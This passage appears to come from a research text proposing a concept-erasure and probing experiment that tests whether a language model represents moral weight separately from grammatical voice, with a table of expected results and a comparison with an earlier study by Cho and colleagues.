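In every structure, the better and worse versions would share their words and topic, so word counts and averaged word vectors would identify the worse version only 50 per cent of the time. Surprise could still be used to identify it if the worse act is usually less expected, so the researchers would have to include enough pairs in which the worse act is more expected.

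They would then compute one direction from the worse acts minus the better ones, and another from the passive sentences minus the active ones. Next, they would erase each direction and train new probes on what is left, using wordings and structures that played no part in finding the directions. If the model stores the two properties separately, the results should look like this:

| Direction erased | Probe for moral weight | Probe for voice |
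|---|---|---|
| None | Accurate | Accurate |
| Moral weight | Chance | Accurate |
| Voice | Accurate | Chance |
| Something irrelevant, such as tense | Accurate | Accurate |

If the model instead stored grammar and moral weight together, erasing either direction would damage both probes. If the moral probe failed even with nothing erased, that layer would have no linear representation of moral weight that depends on who did what, and so nothing to separate from grammar. A probe can stay accurate even if erasure moves the classes closer together, so the researchers should also measure the distance between them.

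Repeating the erasure at every layer would show where the model stops computing with the erased information and only stores it. Erasing voice in an early layer should lower the accuracy of a moral probe in a late layer, and the effect should fade once the model has computed who hit whom. Finally, the researchers could ask the model how wrong each act was and whether each sentence was grammatical, to test whether erasing one direction changes only the matching answer.

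Cho and colleagues have carried out part of this experiment. They crossed morality with grammar, found a direction for each, and tested how reversing the moral direction affected both kinds of rating. But they varied grammar by adding errors, not by using different well-formed structures, and the words alone reveal the moral difference between sentences such as "I donated my kidney" and "I sold counterfeit cancer medication", without the reader needing to know who did what to whom. They also reversed directions, whereas this test would erase them, and they measured the effects through the models' ratings, which can be wrong even when the hidden states represent the two properties separately.
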